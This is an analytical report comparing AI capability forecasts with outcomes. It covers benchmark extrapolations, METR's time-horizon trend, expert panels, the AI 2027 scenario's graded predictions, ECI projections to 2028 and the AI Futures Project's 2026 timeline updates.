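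If models could solve those 82 problems only by remembering the expected answers, the highest score without doing so would be about 84%. A model that remembered them could score higher. Pimpale and colleagues' sigmoid assumed a maximum of 100%, so a forecast of 87% could miss even if it got the models' ability right. The six-point miss is therefore only weak evidence that progress in programming was slower than the trend.

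### METR's seven-month doubling

In 2025, METR extended its original trend, in which the time horizon doubled about every seven months. It projected that by early 2030 models would complete tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, with about 50% reliability, according to the Chinese-language news report *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主* (張, 2025).

Since February 2025, the time horizon has grown much faster than the earlier trend of doubling every seven months. METR's updated measurements put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that month, at about one hour. The trend would have brought the best model to about three hours by February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, two doublings more.

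According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original paper noted that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though only six data points supported this. From the same starting point, those rates would have given a horizon of 5 to 14 hours. The recent trend, though short and noisy, thus gave a better forecast than the long one. In another year the long trend could have done better, since a few unusually good models can make a short trend too steep.

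The assumed doubling time greatly affects forecasts for later dates. Going from a time horizon of 12 hours to one of 167 takes 3.8 doublings, so a model would reach 167 hours around April 2028 with a seven-month doubling time and around May 2027 with a four-month one. METR would need much longer tasks to check either forecast.

### Panels that were too low and a scenario that was too fast

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Later scores could be lower because the problems change over time, but the institute counts 33% as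 the minimum outcome for its question. It concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. In an earlier study, it found that specialists and skilled forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU and two other benchmarks.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, made the opposite error. It describes developments in detail up to the end of 2027, by which time AI has automated its own research and become superintelligent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. He also says that the team gave up some plausibility for detail, since each additional specific claim could turn out to be wrong.

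*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, at which a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The scenario had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, and this slow progress surprised the team.

The grade depends on how one combines the predictions. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute, so the team averaged by category instead. The result for time horizons also depends on the comparison curve. Progress was 66% as fast as in the team's published graph, which contained an error, and 104% as fast as in a central version of the model behind the graph. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule.

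### Whether extrapolation beat judgement

Neither method was clearly more accurate on the three benchmarks that both covered. Pimpale and colleagues came slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, while the survey respondents were almost exactly right on RE-Bench. The respondents also did well on FrontierMath, where they expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%, but they underestimated the top score on a test of computer use, expecting 60% when it was 72.6%.

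The survey does not separate judgement from trend extrapolation, though, because many respondents extended trends themselves and then adjusted the result. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and suspects that the Cybench forecasts were too low partly because some people reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of from past scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

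Forecasts from simple extrapolation were mostly too low, and so were judgements that relied little on trends. *AI 2027* combined trends with expectations about AI speeding up research, and its forecasts were too high. More recently, if METR is right about Anthropic, some of the people who most closely follow whether AI is speeding up research guessed too low. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

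These forecasts missed the same upward bend in the trend, so their errors are not independent evidence that the next forecasts will also be too low. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all of their predictions to models from before the shift to reasoning, and METR's seven-month trend also came mostly from that period. Extrapolation cannot predict a bend in either direction, so if growth in compute or reinforcement learning slows, the same method will produce forecasts that are too high.

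### Three paths from an ECI of 167

GPT-6 Astra had the best public ECI score in September 2026, at 167. The table below projects that score forward at the recent pace of 14 points a year, at half that pace and at twice that pace. Each range is plus or minus 4.4 points, the 90% margin for the difference between two scores whose errors are independent and as large as those of the newest models.

| Date | Half pace | Steady pace | Double pace |
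|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 170.5 (166–175) | 174 (170–178) | 181 (177–185) |
| September 2027 | 174 (170–178) | 181 (177–185) | 195 (191–199) |
| March 2028 | 177.5 (173–182) | 188 (184–192) | 209 (205–213) |

In March 2027, a score of 173 would fit both the half pace and the steady pace, and the ranges for the steady and double paces would still overlap slightly. The steady and double ranges separate in mid-April 2027, and the half and steady ranges separate in about December 2027. If errors are only as large as the usual distance of records from the trend line, the ranges separate sooner, in late January and mid-June 2027 respectively.

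By Ho and colleagues' average figures, better methods alone add about 7 points a year. The half-pace case is therefore roughly what would happen if training compute stopped growing while methods kept improving at their old rate. The expected limits on compute over this period are much milder. The double-pace case would require methods to add about 21 points a year, three times as much as now, with compute growing as before.

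METR found a doubled pace for one company, Anthropic, whereas this table projects the industry frontier. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the frontier did speed up to 1.4 times its earlier pace, it would reach about 177 in March 2027 and 187 that September. With the larger margin, the ranges for that path and the steady one would overlap until the spring of 2028, so even a substantial industry-wide acceleration could go unconfirmed for the whole period.

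### What an index forecast leaves out

An ECI forecast gives expected scores on any benchmark whose difficulty and slope are known. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 174 and the steep slope of ARC-AGI, the best model in March 2027 would score about 32% at the half pace, 50% at the steady pace and 81% at the double pace. With the shallow slope of WeirdML, the scores would be 43%, 50% and 64%.

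Forecasters can't do the same calculation for work that no benchmark covers, because its difficulty on the index is unknown. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. Similarly, respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast benchmarks fairly well, but the median respondent saw only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

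These forecasts also leave out reliability. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and its odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. It would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 hours, and 99% of the time only on those of up to 1.7 hours. A company that can cheaply check the results might still use the model for month-long projects, while one that can't might trust it only with an hour or two of work. Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher quoted by 張, thought that month-long tasks at 50% reliability might affect the economy less than people imagine but would be enough to speed up AI research.

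Economic forecasts have been wrong even when benchmark forecasts were accurate. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 4.8-fold, so part of the error came from extending a trend that then steepened. *AI 2027* shows that revenue and test scores can be only loosely connected. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but scores on SWE-bench Verified that year fell far short of the scenario's.

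### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in 2026, and the revisions show how much judgement goes into a forecast built on a trend. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought would be enough to automate a company's programming from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

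In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has a huge weakness, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated programming, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided that companies don't deliberately slow down much. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. The team also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

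They estimate from METR's figures that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches a doubled pace with 80% of the increase due to AI. Even the fastest of the team's August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The team then used several methods to estimate when the milestone would arrive:

| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
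|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the team's main model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

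The methods agree fairly closely, but their agreement adds less confidence than that of five independent forecasts would, because they rely heavily on the same evidence from inside one company. METR also said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3. With the same 80% share, AI would then be speeding up progress by only about 1.2 times, within the range Greenblatt had expected. When the team also required its model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later than February.

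Company leaders have made vaguer predictions. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on 28 October that he expected AI's help with Google's own research to speed up progress further over the next twelve months. He was describing his own company's prospects, and the blog gives no figure that anyone could check later.

The ECI may show a speedup too late to test the earliest of these dates. If the public frontier had doubled its pace in September 2026, its scores would not clearly separate from the steady trend until sometime between late January and mid-April 2027, around or after the February date from the team's main model.
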